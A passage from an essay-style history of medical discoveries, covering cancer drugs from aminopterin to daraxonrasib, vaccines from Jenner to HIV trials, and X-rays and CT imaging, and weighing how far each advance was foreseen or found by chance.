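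Between November 1947 and April 1948, Farber and Louis Diamond gave one of these, aminopterin, to 16 children. Ten had temporary remissions, although most of those ten had been critically ill when treatment began, according to *Dr. Sidney Farber (1903-1973)*. Lederle's chemists soon made a related drug, methotrexate, which in 1956 cured a woman with choriocarcinoma, a cancer that grows from placental tissue. This was the first time drugs had cured a solid tumour.

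Farber was looking for a leukaemia treatment throughout, and the surprise changed how he pursued it, so his discovery fits Roberts's pseudoserendipity. After that, the work went much as he expected, even though nobody yet knew the structure of DNA or could explain in any detail how the drug stopped cells from multiplying.

### Rosenberg's electrodes

Barnett Rosenberg, a biophysicist at Michigan State University, was not working on cancer when he came across cisplatin. Pictures of dividing cells reminded him of iron filings around a magnet, and he wondered whether an electric field could affect cell division. His group used platinum electrodes to pass a current through a culture of *E. coli*. *From Cancer Patient to Provider* explains that they chose platinum because people thought it was biologically inactive. The bacteria stopped dividing but kept growing, into threads up to 300 times their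 normal length. When the current stopped, they began dividing again.

A platinum compound had caused this effect, not the electric field, though the result had looked like good evidence for Rosenberg's idea. The compound formed when the current released platinum from the electrodes and the platinum reacted with ammonium salts in the liquid. *Metallodrugs* reports that the group first identified the wrong platinum compound as the cause, and found only after many more experiments that ultraviolet light was converting it into an active one.

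*The Role of Tumour Metabolism in Cisplatin Resistance* credits T. Krigas with testing the products of the reaction separately until one made the bacteria grow into threads. Krigas then made a version with the platinum in a different chemical state, which worked better. This version comes in two forms, with its two chlorine atoms either next to each other or on opposite sides of the platinum. Only the first form, cisplatin, worked.

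The Italian chemist Michele Peyrone had made the same compound in 1845, according to *Cisplatin in Liver Cancer Therapy*. For more than a century, nobody had a reason to try it on a tumour. Rosenberg had a reason because it stopped cells from dividing, and in 1969 his group reported that it worked against two cancers in mice. Trials in patients began in 1971, and the FDA approved it in 1978. In one early trial, cisplatin combined with two other drugs produced complete remissions in about three-quarters of the men with advanced testicular cancer.

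Rosenberg had not foreseen cisplatin or its use, but a broad enough search might have found it without him. Routine screening at the National Cancer Institute (NCI) found the parent compound of another cancer drug, mitoxantrone. A chemical company had made that compound as an ink and sent it to the NCI, where it was unexpectedly active. Chemists made 47 variants without improving on it, then borrowed features from an existing cancer drug, doxorubicin, and got a compound ten times as active.

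*Historical Perspective and Current Trends in Anticancer Drug Development* presents mitoxantrone as an accidental discovery. Nobody expected that particular ink to work, but the NCI ran its screening programme to find active compounds that nobody would have suspected. The programme screened more than 11,000 compounds in its first five years. Its standard tests included the two mouse cancers on which Rosenberg tried Peyrone's compound, cisplatin, so cisplatin would probably have passed if somebody had submitted it.

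### Imatinib, step by step

In 1960 Peter Nowell and David Hungerford in Philadelphia saw an unusually small chromosome in cells from people with chronic myeloid leukaemia, a cancer of white blood cells. Nowell had rinsed his slides with tap water, which made the cells swell and helped him see the chromosomes clearly. Many scientists assumed that such abnormalities were a consequence of cancer rather than a cause. In 1973 Janet Rowley in Chicago used new staining methods to show that chromosomes 9 and 22 had swapped pieces.

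By 1985 researchers had found that the swap joins two genes, *BCR* and *ABL*. They already knew *ABL* from research on a virus that causes leukaemia in mice, the kind of tumour virus research that the US War on Cancer supported. The joined gene makes a kinase that is always switched on. In 1990 scientists put this gene into mouse marrow cells and the mice developed a similar leukaemia, which was strong evidence that the gene caused the disease.

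Meanwhile, chemists at the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy, later part of Novartis, were looking for kinase inhibitors. They started from a compound found in a screen against a different kinase. Adding a small chemical group removed its activity against that kinase, and the new compound blocked ABL and a few other kinases. The oncologist Brian Druker, who wanted a drug for this leukaemia, tested several of the company's compounds on patients' cells. In 1996 he and his colleagues reported that the best one, imatinib, cut the number of leukaemia colonies by more than 90% and had little effect on normal ones.

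The first trial of imatinib began in 1998. Blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients who took at least 300 mg a day, although interferon, then the standard drug, had not worked for them. The abnormal chromosome disappeared from the marrow samples of seven. In a later trial of 1,106 newly diagnosed patients, the chromosome became undetectable within 18 months in an estimated 76% of those on imatinib, compared with 15% of those on interferon combined with an older drug. The FDA approved imatinib in May 2001.

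Druker and the chemists had foreseen the aim, the route and the use, but they had much less reason to expect such a strong and lasting effect. Hundreds of human kinases have similar active sites, so many chemists doubted that a drug could block one without poisoning the patient. Cancers also tend to evolve resistance to a drug, as J.D.'s had. In patients in the final, aggressive stage of the leukaemia, imatinib often worked at first, but most relapsed within months. These patients had the same faulty kinase, but their cells had also acquired other mutations. Imatinib did so well in the early stage because the faulty kinase drives most of the disease at that point.

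Imatinib's second use came from a separate discovery. Gastrointestinal stromal tumours are rare cancers of the gut wall, and in 1998 Japanese researchers reported that many have a mutation in a kinase called KIT. Laboratory tests had shown that imatinib also blocks KIT. In 2000 doctors in Helsinki gave it to a woman with the disease, and her tumours shrank within weeks. In a trial of 147 patients, tumours shrank substantially in 54%, whereas chemotherapy had shrunk them that much in fewer than 5%.

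The researchers who designed imatinib for leukaemia could not have foreseen this use, because nobody yet knew what drove these tumours. But once researchers had found the mutation, they could predict that the drug might work, whereas thalidomide's use in leprosy depended on a doctor noticing an unexpected effect.

### Kinase inhibitors after imatinib

Gefitinib blocks EGFR, a kinase that many lung cancers make in large amounts. The FDA approved it in 2003 after tumours shrank in about 10% of patients whose earlier treatments had failed. A larger trial then found no significant gain in survival. In 2004 two groups in Boston examined tumours from the few patients who had responded well and found that most had mutations in the *EGFR* gene.

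In a later trial in Asia that compared gefitinib with chemotherapy, gefitinib shrank tumours in 71% of patients with an EGFR mutation and 1% of those without one. Its developers had been right to target EGFR, but they had focused on how much of the protein a tumour contained, and whether it was mutated turned out to matter much more. They learned which patients to treat by studying the few who had responded unusually well.

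Even a mutation does not always predict whether a drug will work. In 2002 researchers found that many melanomas have a mutation in the kinase BRAF. By 2011 vemurafenib, a drug designed to block the mutated form, was shrinking tumours in 48% of melanoma patients with the mutation, though the cancer began to grow again after about five months on average. Some bowel cancers have the same mutation, but vemurafenib shrank tumours in only one of 21 patients. Researchers found in the laboratory that blocking BRAF in bowel cancer cells makes EGFR more active, which keeps the cells growing, so they combined drugs against both, which helped.

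### KRAS

KRAS is a small protein that makes cells grow when it carries a molecule called GTP. Researchers had found mutated forms in human tumours by the early 1980s, slightly before anyone identified the BCR-ABL fusion. More than 90% of pancreatic cancers have a mutation in a RAS gene, usually *KRAS*. But for decades cancer researchers called KRAS "undruggable", because it is smooth, with no obvious pocket for a drug, and holds GTP so tightly that the GTP would be hard to displace with a drug.

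Companies first tried to block KRAS indirectly. A fatty tail anchors KRAS to the cell membrane, where it works, so they made drugs to block the enzyme that attaches the tail. The drugs blocked that enzyme, but cells used another enzyme instead. In a trial of 688 people with pancreatic cancer, median survival was 193 days with chemotherapy plus one of these drugs, tipifarnib, and 182 days with chemotherapy without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

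In 2013 Kevan Shokat's group in San Francisco tested several hundred small chemical fragments on a KRAS mutant called G12C and found one that opened a pocket nobody had seen before. The pocket exists only when KRAS is switched off. G12C turned out to switch off often enough for a drug to bind there, although many researchers had thought the mutants were permanently on. Sotorasib, which binds in this pocket, became the first approved KRAS inhibitor in 2021, after tumours shrank in 36% of 124 lung cancer patients. In a larger trial it delayed the cancer's growth by about a month compared with chemotherapy, but patients lived no longer.

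G12C is rare in pancreatic cancer, but daraxonrasib, from the American company Revolution Medicines, works on many RAS mutants. It first binds to cyclophilin A, a common protein inside cells, and the pair then attaches to RAS in its active state. The chemists drew on sanglifehrin, a cyclophilin-binding compound from a soil bacterium.

O'Reilly, Wainberg and Wolpin (2026) led a trial of daraxonrasib in 500 people whose pancreatic cancer had spread and had progressed despite earlier treatment. Median survival was 13.2 months with daraxonrasib and 6.7 months with chemotherapy. The drug also blocks normal RAS, which healthy cells need, so it could have been too toxic to use. But only 1.2% of patients stopped taking it because of side effects, compared with 11.2% on chemotherapy. The FDA (2026) approved daraxonrasib on 26 August. In KPBS's *FDA approves landmark pancreatic cancer drug that's shown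 to improve survival* (2026), one cancer doctor called it "not a cure but a significant improvement".

| Drug and cancer | Mutation found | FDA approval | Patients who responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imatinib, chronic myeloid leukaemia | 1985 | 2001 | 98% (blood counts) |
| Imatinib, gastrointestinal stromal tumours | 1998 | 2002 | 54% |
| Gefitinib, lung cancer with an *EGFR* mutation | 2004 | 2003, for lung cancer in general | 71% |
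| Vemurafenib, melanoma with a *BRAF* mutation | 2002 | 2011 | 48% |
| Vemurafenib, bowel cancer with a *BRAF* mutation | 2002 | Not approved alone | 5% |
| Sotorasib, lung cancer with KRAS G12C | Early 1980s | 2021 | 36% |
| Daraxonrasib, pancreatic cancer | Early 1980s | 2026 | 33% |

Researchers who knew a drug's target still could not predict how many patients would respond, or for how long. Of the drugs in the table, only imatinib came close to helping everyone, and its result in leukaemia is not strictly comparable with the others, which measure tumour shrinkage. Sotorasib and daraxonrasib shrank tumours in similar shares of patients, but only daraxonrasib clearly extended survival. The two trials involved different cancers, and about a third of the chemotherapy group in the sotorasib trial later took a KRAS inhibitor, which would have hidden some of sotorasib's benefit. The daraxonrasib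 trial did not allow patients to switch.

The plans for the daraxonrasib trial give a rough idea of what its designers expected. To calculate how many patients they needed, the designers assumed a hazard ratio of 0.70, meaning that at any given time patients on the drug would die at 70% of the rate of those on chemotherapy. If death rates stayed constant, that would raise median survival from 6.6 months to about 9.4. The actual ratio was 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.54).

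A National Cancer Institute blog post describes this as far better than expected. That may overstate the surprise, because trial designers often assume a modest benefit so that they do not miss one. This trial's designers assumed a ratio of 0.54 for the time before the cancer grew or the patient died, and the result was 0.45, which is within the margin of error. But they were much too cautious about how long patients would live.

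## Vaccines: planned work with unplanned steps

Vaccine developers have nearly always known from the start that they wanted to protect people against a particular disease. People who survive smallpox or measles rarely catch it again, and a vaccine is meant to give the same protection without the disease. Vaccines are therefore the strongest example in medicine of advances whose aim was foreseen. But several of them depended on a step that nobody had planned, and researchers have tried for more than 40 years to make an HIV vaccine without success.

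### Jenner and cowpox

In the 18th century, English doctors protected healthy people from smallpox by scratching material from a patient's sores into their skin. This usually caused a mild case, but it killed one or two people in every hundred, and treated people could infect others. Edward Jenner, a country doctor in Gloucestershire, wanted a safer method. Farm workers who had caught cowpox, a mild disease of cattle, seemed not to catch smallpox. In May 1796 Jenner took material from a cowpox sore on a milkmaid's hand and scratched it into the arm of an eight-year-old boy, James Phipps. Six weeks later he did the same with smallpox, and the boy stayed well.

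Jenner had expected this result. Cadeddu (1985), in *Pasteur et le choléra des poules*, quotes Louis Pasteur's remark that country people already knew about cowpox. A Dorset farmer, Benjamin Jesty, had given cowpox to his wife and sons in 1774. Jenner tested the belief that cowpox protected against smallpox and persuaded other doctors of it.

Extending Jenner's success to other diseases was harder, because he had relied on a mild natural relative of smallpox. In the mid-19th century, the French doctor Joseph-Alexandre Auzias-Turenne tried to protect people from syphilis by inoculating them with material from syphilis sores, and he eventually recommended this for all French infants. He had much the same aim as Jenner but no safe version of the disease, and his method did not last.

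### Pasteur's old culture

Pasteur's vaccine against chicken cholera was the first made in a laboratory, and its discovery is usually described as an accident. In this account, he left some cultures of the bacterium behind when he went on holiday in the summer of 1879. In the autumn, these old cultures made hens ill but did not kill them. The same hens then survived a fresh, deadly culture, and Pasteur realised that he had vaccinated them. Gavi's *Scrutiny or public spectacle?* still attributes the discovery to a culture accidentally left exposed to air.

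Pasteur's family kept his notebooks private for decades. When Cadeddu read them, he found a different sequence of events. In a note dated 4 March 1880, Pasteur recalled asking his assistant Émile Roux to revive four cultures set aside in July. They grew slowly, and Roux, thinking they were dead, gave two hens one of the July cultures. Both survived, as in the story. Eight days later Roux inoculated the hens again with one of the slow-growing cultures, and both died within four days.

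Blood from one of the dead hens started a new culture, and on 20 December Pasteur noticed that someone had mistakenly grown it in broth that had turned acid. In January, all 12 hens given a descendant of this culture survived, while only four of the 12 given a more recent culture did. Three of those four then died when he tested whether they were protected. At one point he wrote that the idea of vaccinating with an old culture had vanished. By 23 January he was convinced that a vaccine worked if it made the hens ill enough. He first suggested publicly in October that oxygen weakened the bacteria.

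Cadeddu's conclusion that chance had no importance in the discovery goes further than his evidence. He suspects that Roux was deliberately testing acid broth, but he admits he has no direct proof, and Pasteur called its use a mistake. So there probably was an accident, but instead of a vaccine it gave Pasteur a puzzle that took months to solve.

Pasteur's discovery fits Roberts's pseudoserendipity because he was already looking for a way to prevent infectious disease. Others were looking too. *The Prevention of Infectious Disease by Inoculation*, an editorial from January 1881, describes work on anthrax by Toussaint in France and by Burdon-Sanderson and Greenfield in Britain. Pasteur misunderstood why inoculation worked, thinking that the weakened microbes used up nutrients that later ones would need.

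### Growing poliovirus without nerve tissue

By the 1930s, researchers wanted to make a polio vaccine from killed or weakened virus but could not produce enough virus safely. In 1936, Albert Sabin and Peter Olitsky grew the virus in nerve tissue from human embryos but failed with other tissues. This supported the common belief that poliovirus grew only in nerve cells. A vaccine made from nerve tissue was dangerous because traces of the tissue could provoke the immune system to attack the patient's brain. In 1935, two teams had tested vaccines made from the spinal cords of infected monkeys on thousands of American children, some of whom developed polio soon afterwards.

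John Enders, Thomas Weller and Frederick Robbins solved this problem in Boston while working on other viruses. In *The cultivation of the poliomyelitis viruses in tissue culture*, Enders, Robbins and Weller (1954) recall that they had no immediate plans to study polio in 1948. They had just grown mumps virus by keeping the same cells and replacing the liquid around them, instead of moving material to a new culture every three or four days as most researchers did. This kept the cells alive for a month or more. They then prepared cultures of human embryonic skin and muscle, hoping to grow the chickenpox virus.

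They had a strain of poliovirus in a nearby storage cabinet, and they realized they had prepared the experiment "almost without conscious effort". They added the virus to some of the cultures, and it multiplied. Large amounts of virus appeared only after eight days, so the slower method may have helped. Sabin and Olitsky had also used a strain that had passed through many monkey brains and had probably adapted to nerve tissue.

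The three did have a reason to try, because patients' faeces contained so much poliovirus that it was hard to believe the nervous system had produced it all. But Enders and colleagues write that many of the circumstances that led them to polio were impossible to define in advance, and they compare part of their work to what the physiologist Claude Bernard called "fishing in troubled waters".

They also found that the virus visibly killed the cells in the culture. Researchers could now measure the virus, identify its type and test blood for antibodies in a few days. Previously they had needed large numbers of animals, which for two of the three types had to be monkeys or other primates. The polio work also benefited from Fleming's and Waksman's earlier discoveries, because penicillin and streptomycin helped keep bacteria out of the cultures.

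### The Salk and Sabin vaccines

Once poliovirus could grow in ordinary tissue, the remaining work was largely planned. At the University of Pittsburgh, Jonas Salk grew all three types of the virus in monkey kidney cells and killed them with formaldehyde. He had worked on a killed influenza vaccine, so he was adapting a method he knew.

The 1954 trial of Salk's polio vaccine involved more than 1.8 million American children. In some areas, doctors offered the vaccine to second-graders and compared them with first- and third-graders. In others, children received either the vaccine or a placebo at random, and neither their families nor their doctors knew which. The second comparison is more reliable because families who accept a vaccine may differ from those who refuse it.

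In the placebo areas, 33 of the 200,745 children who had the vaccine developed paralytic polio, compared with 115 of the 201,229 who had the placebo. The vaccine prevented about 71% of paralytic cases. The government licensed it on 12 April 1955, the day the results came out. Within weeks, doctors found that some batches from one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, contained live virus. These batches paralysed about 200 people and killed ten.

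Sabin wanted a vaccine that people could swallow, made from live but weakened virus. Poliovirus multiplies in the gut, so a weakened strain could provoke immunity there and help stop the virus from spreading. Soviet doctors gave his vaccine to millions of people in 1959, and American regulators began licensing it in 1961. Salk and Sabin disagreed for decades about whose approach was better, but each had chosen his in advance and produced a vaccine that worked.

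### Blumberg's search for inherited differences

Researchers had long wanted to find the virus that causes hepatitis B, a liver disease that can spread through blood transfusions. They had tried to grow it in cell cultures and animals, with little success. Baruch Blumberg was studying how inherited blood proteins vary between people when he found the first firm evidence of the virus.

*Australia Antigen and the Biology of Hepatitis B* (Blumberg, 1976) describes a method that uses blood serum from patients who have had many transfusions. These patients may develop antibodies against proteins that their donors inherited and they did not. When a patient's serum meets a sample containing such a protein in a gel, a visible line forms. In 1963, serum from a New York haemophilia patient reacted with only one of 24 samples, which came from an Aboriginal Australian. Blumberg's group called the unknown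 protein the Australia antigen.

The antigen was rare in healthy Americans but common in leukaemia patients who had received transfusions. Blumberg thought that people with the antigen might be more prone to leukaemia. To test this, his group examined people with Down's syndrome, who have a higher risk of the disease, and found the antigen in about 30% of them. This matched his prediction, but probably because the patients lived together in a large institution, where hepatitis B spreads easily, rather than because of their leukaemia risk.

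The explanation changed in 1966, when one of these patients, James Bair, tested positive for the antigen after earlier testing negative, which should not happen with an inherited protein. Tests showed that he had also developed hepatitis, and the group soon found the antigen in many other hepatitis patients. In 1967 Barbara Werner, a technician in the laboratory, felt unwell, tested her own blood and diagnosed herself with hepatitis.

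The first use was screening donated blood. At one Philadelphia hospital, hepatitis after transfusion fell from 18% of patients to 6% after screening began in 1969, though the comparison was with earlier patients, so other changes may have contributed. That year Blumberg and Irving Millman proposed a vaccine. Carriers' blood contains large numbers of empty particles made of the virus's outer protein. Once purified, these particles could train the immune system, so developers would not have to grow the virus as they had for earlier viral vaccines.

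In a New York trial of 1,083 gay men, published in 1980, a hepatitis B vaccine made from the virus's surface antigen, a protein, reduced infections by about 92%. A later version used the same protein made in yeast. Taiwan began vaccinating newborns in 1984, and liver cancer in children there fell by about half over the next decade. *Baruch Samuel Blumberg* (London, 2024) traces this kind of cancer prevention back to the antigen.

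Blumberg wrote that he could not have planned the investigation to find the cause of hepatitis B, and he used this to argue against funding only research with specific goals. He is right about his own work, but others were getting close by more direct methods. Alfred Prince in New York was deliberately looking for signs of the virus in transfusion patients, and in 1968 he reported an antigen that turned out to be the same as Blumberg's. Without Blumberg, researchers would probably have found the antigen a few years later.

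### What made the Covid-19 vaccines possible

An mRNA vaccine contains genetic instructions that make the body's cells produce a protein from a virus, so that the immune system learns to recognise it. The idea dates from around 1990, but mRNA made in a laboratory caused inflammation. At the University of Pennsylvania, Katalin Karikó wanted to use mRNA to make therapeutic proteins, and Drew Weissman wanted an HIV vaccine. They noticed that some natural RNA from mammals caused much less inflammation than their laboratory-made mRNA.

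Natural RNA contains many chemically altered nucleosides, the building blocks of RNA. In 2005 Karikó and Weissman reported that putting some of these into laboratory-made RNA greatly reduced the inflammation it caused. They later found that cells also made more protein from it. The Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines both use a modified nucleoside. CureVac's Covid-19 vaccine used unmodified mRNA and was only about 48% effective, although its lower dose and newer variants of the virus may also have contributed.

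Another enabling step came from research on respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which causes lung infections. In the 1960s a vaccine made from killed RSV had made some children's illness worse, and two died. One of the virus's proteins changes shape when the virus enters a cell, and the best antibodies recognise the shape the protein has before entry. In 2013 Jason McLellan, Barney Graham and their colleagues showed how to lock the protein in this shape. McLellan, Graham and others then found that changing two amino acids in the spike protein of the coronavirus that causes MERS kept that protein in its pre-entry shape.

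Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020. Within days, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) settled on a vaccine design with the same two changes, and they gave a volunteer the first dose on 16 March. The NIH's Anthony Fauci had predicted that a vaccine would take 12 to 18 months. Many experts thought even this was optimistic, because the fastest earlier vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years.

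British regulators authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, less than 11 months after the sequence came out. The vaccine was 95% effective in a trial of about 43,000 people, with eight cases of Covid-19 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. In August Fauci had said scientists were hoping for at least 75%, and the FDA had set a minimum of 50%. Few people had foreseen both how quickly the vaccine would arrive and how well it would work, though its protection against infection later weakened as the virus changed.

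Neither enabling step was essential for producing a vaccine in 2020. The Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine used neither mRNA nor the two changes to the spike, and it was about 70% effective in its early trials. British regulators authorised it on 30 December. Large government orders and overlapping stages of testing accounted for much of the speed, whatever the method.

### The HIV vaccine forecast

On 23 April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that government scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS. In her statement, enclosed with a letter from a senior health official (McGinnis, 1984), she hoped for a vaccine "ready for testing in about two years". Many people remember a bolder promise. NZPA-Reuter's *Researchers claim A.I.D.S. breakthrough* reported that a vaccine might be developed within two years, and the Office of NIH History's *In Their Own Words* gives a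 similar version.

The two-year forecast for testing was only slightly too short, since the first American trial began in 1987. But *Background on AIDS Virus* (1984), which the government issued on the same day as the forecast, also stated that the discovery would lead to an effective vaccine, and there is still none more than 40 years later.

According to GeekWeek's *Prace nad szczepionką na HIV przyspieszają. Niemcy odkryli potężne przeciwciało*, early HIV vaccines used a laboratory-made version of HIV's outer protein, following a method that had recently worked for hepatitis B. HIV mutates so fast that antibodies against one strain did little against the others. Later trials tried other approaches.

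| Trial | Year of result or halt | Vaccine | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAX003 and VAX004 | 2003 | Outer protein | No protection |
| STEP | 2007 | Cold virus carrying HIV genes | Stopped; infections rose in some vaccinated men |
| RV144 | 2009 | Canarypox virus carrying HIV genes, then outer protein | 31% fewer infections |
| HVTN 702 (Uhambo) | 2020 | RV144's vaccine, adapted for southern Africa | No protection |
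| Imbokodo | 2021 | Different cold virus carrying fragments of several strains, then outer protein | No significant protection |
| Mosaico | 2023 | Similar to Imbokodo's | Stopped for lack of effect |

RV144, in Thailand, is still the only HIV vaccine trial with a statistically significant benefit, but the evidence was thin, with 51 infections in the vaccine group and 74 in the placebo group. aidsmap's *Scientists are developing on-target HIV vaccines to avoid unhelpful immune responses* (2026) reports that the Uhambo vaccine provoked a stronger immune response overall but still failed. One theory is that a different adjuvant, an ingredient that boosts the immune response, directed that response at the wrong parts of the virus. But the strains of HIV also differed, and RV144's result may have been partly luck.

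The Imbokodo trial is the clearest warning against relying on a proven method. Its HIV vaccine used the same carrier virus as Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine, as Scrip's *A HIV Vaccine Proves Elusive Again As J&J Study Fails* points out. The carrier delivered its genes in both vaccines, but the immune response was enough to protect people only from Covid-19.

Most people who catch smallpox, polio or Covid-19 recover, and so do most adults who catch hepatitis B. Their recovery showed vaccine developers that the immune system could defeat these viruses. The immune system almost never clears HIV on its own, so in 1984 researchers had no natural example of successful immunity to copy. They had a clear goal and methods that had worked on other viruses, but they did not know what kind of immune response would protect people or how to produce it.

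### A new route, still unproven

Some people with HIV eventually make broadly neutralising antibodies, which block many strains. These antibodies usually come too late to control the person's own infection, but a vaccine might produce them before infection. Very few immune cells can develop into ones that make these antibodies, so researchers are trying a series of different injections, the first to activate those rare cells and the rest to guide their development.

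Hindustan Times' *Train the cell, then deploy* describes a 2026 test of this approach in monkeys. Neutralising antibodies appeared in the blood of 44% of the animals, but only one animal reached a level that the researchers expected to be protective, and they did not expose any of the monkeys to the virus. In Free Press Journal's *Experimental HIV Vaccine Shows Breakthrough Promise In Primate Study*, Shane Crotty, one of the project's leaders, compared the project to the Apollo programme because reaching the goal required many discoveries. But Apollo's engineers already understood the physics of reaching the Moon, whereas HIV researchers cannot yet be sure that their approach will provide protection.

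AVAC's *Px Wire* (2026) reported another reason for caution in August. In a trial that gave people two broadly neutralising antibodies directly, the combination did not protect them from HIV. Other antibodies, or higher levels, might still work. Gray (2026) expects that the next large trial to test whether an HIV vaccine prevents infection is at least five years away.

Meanwhile, a drug has come close to achieving the original aim. Lenacapavir, injected every six months, prevents nearly all HIV infections. allAfrica's *Twice-Yearly Lenacapavir Continues to Show Strong HIV Prevention Results* reports no new infections among women in one study during the first year after all participants were offered the drug. This success makes a vaccine harder to test. Researchers cannot ethically withhold effective prevention from a comparison group, and with so few infections, a trial would need a huge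 number of participants to show whether the vaccine adds any protection.

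## Medical imaging: X-rays, CT and MRI

Before 1895, doctors could not make a picture of the inside of a living body. They had reasons to want one, such as locating a bullet or seeing how a bone had broken, but nobody knew how to make one. X-rays, which first made such pictures possible, were discovered in a physics experiment that had no medical purpose. With computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), by contrast, the inventors worked out on paper how to make the pictures before they had made any.

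### Röntgen's glowing screen

In the autumn of 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen, a physicist at the University of Würzburg, was studying cathode rays, which appear when electricity passes through a glass tube with almost no air in it. *The Röntgen Ray* reports that he was following up work by Heinrich Hertz, who had found that cathode rays pass through thin metal films, and by Hertz's assistant Philipp Lenard, who had built a tube with a small aluminium window to let the rays out into the air.

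On 8 November Röntgen covered a tube with black cardboard, darkened the room and saw a faint green glow on a card coated with barium platinocyanide, a fluorescent chemical. The cardboard blocked ultraviolet light, and cathode rays fade within a few centimetres of air, yet Röntgen reported in his first paper that the coating still glowed two metres from the tube. According to Glasser (1931), in *W. C. Roentgen and the Discovery of the Roentgen Rays*, he later told an audience that he had found "by accident" that the rays went through black paper, and that he had suspected some deception until photographs confirmed it.

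Over the next few weeks Röntgen put objects between the tube and the screen. He found that the rays passed through a thousand-page book, while 1.5 mm of lead stopped nearly all of them. When he put his hand there, he saw the shadows of its bones. Magnets deflect cathode rays, but they did not deflect the new rays. When he used a magnet to move the cathode rays inside the tube, the new rays came from wherever the cathode rays now struck the glass. He tentatively explained X-rays as lengthwise vibrations of the ether, which was wrong, but his measurements proved accurate.

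Röntgen submitted the paper on 28 December and sent prints of nine X-ray pictures to about half a dozen scientists on 1 January, according to *Spectacular rediscovery of the original prints of radiographs Roentgen sent to Lorentz* (Zonneveld, 2020). Glasser recounts that one recipient in Vienna lent his prints to a fellow scientist whose father published a newspaper there. By 6 January the news was being telegraphed from London, and a neurologist was speaking about it to a medical society in Berlin. Doctors soon used X-rays to examine fractures, and 1,044 scientific articles on X-rays appeared in the first year, according to *Medical Imaging*.

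Glasser denies that the discovery was accidental. He says that only Röntgen's glance at the screen was accidental, and points out that Crookes, Goodspeed, Goldstein, Lenard and others had made similar observations without following them up. This shows how much depended on Röntgen's skill, but the discovery still fits Walpole's strict definition of serendipity, which requires "sagacity" as well as accident, because Röntgen was investigating cathode rays and found something else. Since several others had come close, somebody would probably have recognised X-rays within a few years without him.

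### Working out a picture from sums

At Röntgen's only public lecture on the rays, a surgeon named Schönborn warned that they would probably be of little use for diagnosing internal disorders. He was partly right about soft organs. An ordinary X-ray picture shows organs at different depths on top of one another, and it hardly distinguishes one soft tissue from another. CT avoids the overlap by sending narrow beams through a thin slice of the body from many directions and calculating how strongly each small part of the slice absorbs X-rays.

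Suppose that a beam enters with intensity I₀ and leaves with intensity I. If we divide its path into small squares of equal width, then

ln(I₀ / I) = μ₁ + μ₂ + μ₃ + …

where each μ is the absorption in one square. Every beam therefore gives a sum, and the problem is to recover the separate numbers. Here is a slice with only four squares:

| | Left | Right | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 1 | 5 |
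| Bottom | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Column sum | 6 | 7 | 13 |

The diagonals add up to 10 (4 + 6) and 3 (1 + 2). A scanner would measure the sums but not the four numbers themselves. The row and column sums alone are not enough to identify the numbers, because they are the same for a grid with 5 and 0 on top and 1 and 7 below. That grid's diagonals, however, add up to 12 and 1.

Knowing the diagonal sums makes the answer easy to find. Each square lies on one row, one column and one diagonal. Adding those three sums counts the square three times and every other square once, so subtracting the total of 13 leaves twice the square's number. For the top left square, 5 + 6 + 10 = 21, 21 − 13 = 8, and half of 8 is 4. The same steps give 1, 2 and 6 for the others.

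Adding each measurement back along the line it came from is called back projection. The resulting picture is blurred because every square also picks up something from its neighbours. The subtraction removes this blur. Real scanners apply a more elaborate correction to many more squares. *Computed tomography turns 50* (Boone and McCollough, 2021) reports that the first scanner for patients took 14,400 readings to make an image of 80 by 80 squares.

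The Austrian mathematician Johann Radon had solved the general problem in 1917, for a picture that varies smoothly instead of in squares. To find its value f at a point P, take all the lines that pass at a distance q from P and let F(q) be the average of their sums. Then

f(P) = −(1/π) ∫₀^∞ dF(q) / q

The formula adds up how F changes as the lines move away from P. Dividing by q gives most weight to changes close to P. Radon proved that the sums contain all the information needed to recover the picture, but in 1917 nobody had a computer to do the arithmetic.

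### Cormack and Hounsfield

Allan Cormack, a physicist in Cape Town, came to the problem through radiotherapy. In *Early Two-Dimensional Reconstruction and Recent Topics Stemming from It*, Cormack (1979) recalls working part-time in 1956 at a hospital where staff planned radiation doses with charts that treated the body as uniform. Better planning required a map of how strongly each part of the body absorbed radiation, and he soon saw that such a map would also help with diagnosis. He could not find the mathematics for making one, so he worked it out himself. In 1963 he tested his method on an aluminium and plastic disc representing a head with two tumours, and his calculated values agreed well with the true ones.

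Cormack's papers of 1963 and 1964 drew "virtually no response", although a Swiss centre for avalanche research asked for a copy. He learned of Radon's work only in the 1970s. By then a radio astronomer and electron microscopists had also solved versions of the problem. AuntMinnieEurope's *CT's origins hold relevance for today's users* reports that a group in Kiev built a medical CT scanner in 1958.

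Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British music and electronics company EMI, did not know of Cormack's work when he started his own. In 1967 he wondered whether someone could calculate the contents of a closed box from readings taken through it. *How CT happened* (Schulz, Stein and Pelc, 2021) describes how he recovered a 3 by 3 grid of numbers by hand from sums in the same four directions as in the example above. In October 1968, before he had made any images, his funding proposal predicted that a scanner could detect differences in absorption of less than 1% and might find tumours.

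Radiologists were discouraging because they had long wanted sharper X-ray pictures, and CT would produce coarser ones at greater expense. A group at Siemens had the same idea in 1967 but gave up because it wanted scans as sharp as X-ray film, which computers of the time could not produce. Hounsfield expected his method to be about a hundred times as sensitive as ordinary X-rays, and that sensitivity could matter more than sharpness for telling soft tissues apart.

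Hounsfield's first machine used parts from an old lathe and took nine days to scan an object. Hounsfield (1979) recalls in *Computed Medical Imaging* that a preserved human brain gave encouraging pictures, but the preservative had exaggerated the contrast, so he checked the results with fresh bullocks' brains. He still worried that tumours might not show up. On 1 October 1971, the radiologist James Ambrose used a faster machine at a London hospital to scan a woman with a suspected brain tumour. The picture clearly showed a dark cyst, and surgeons removed the tumour.

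Hounsfield had foreseen the aim, the method and the main use, and £69,000 in funding covered the work up to the first patient scan. Few people foresaw the demand. An early estimate put the world market at 12 machines, partly because the first scanner relied on a distant mainframe computer to produce its images. Cheaper minicomputers soon removed that obstacle. By 1979 about 1,000 hospitals had scanners, and Americans now have more than 90 million CT examinations a year.

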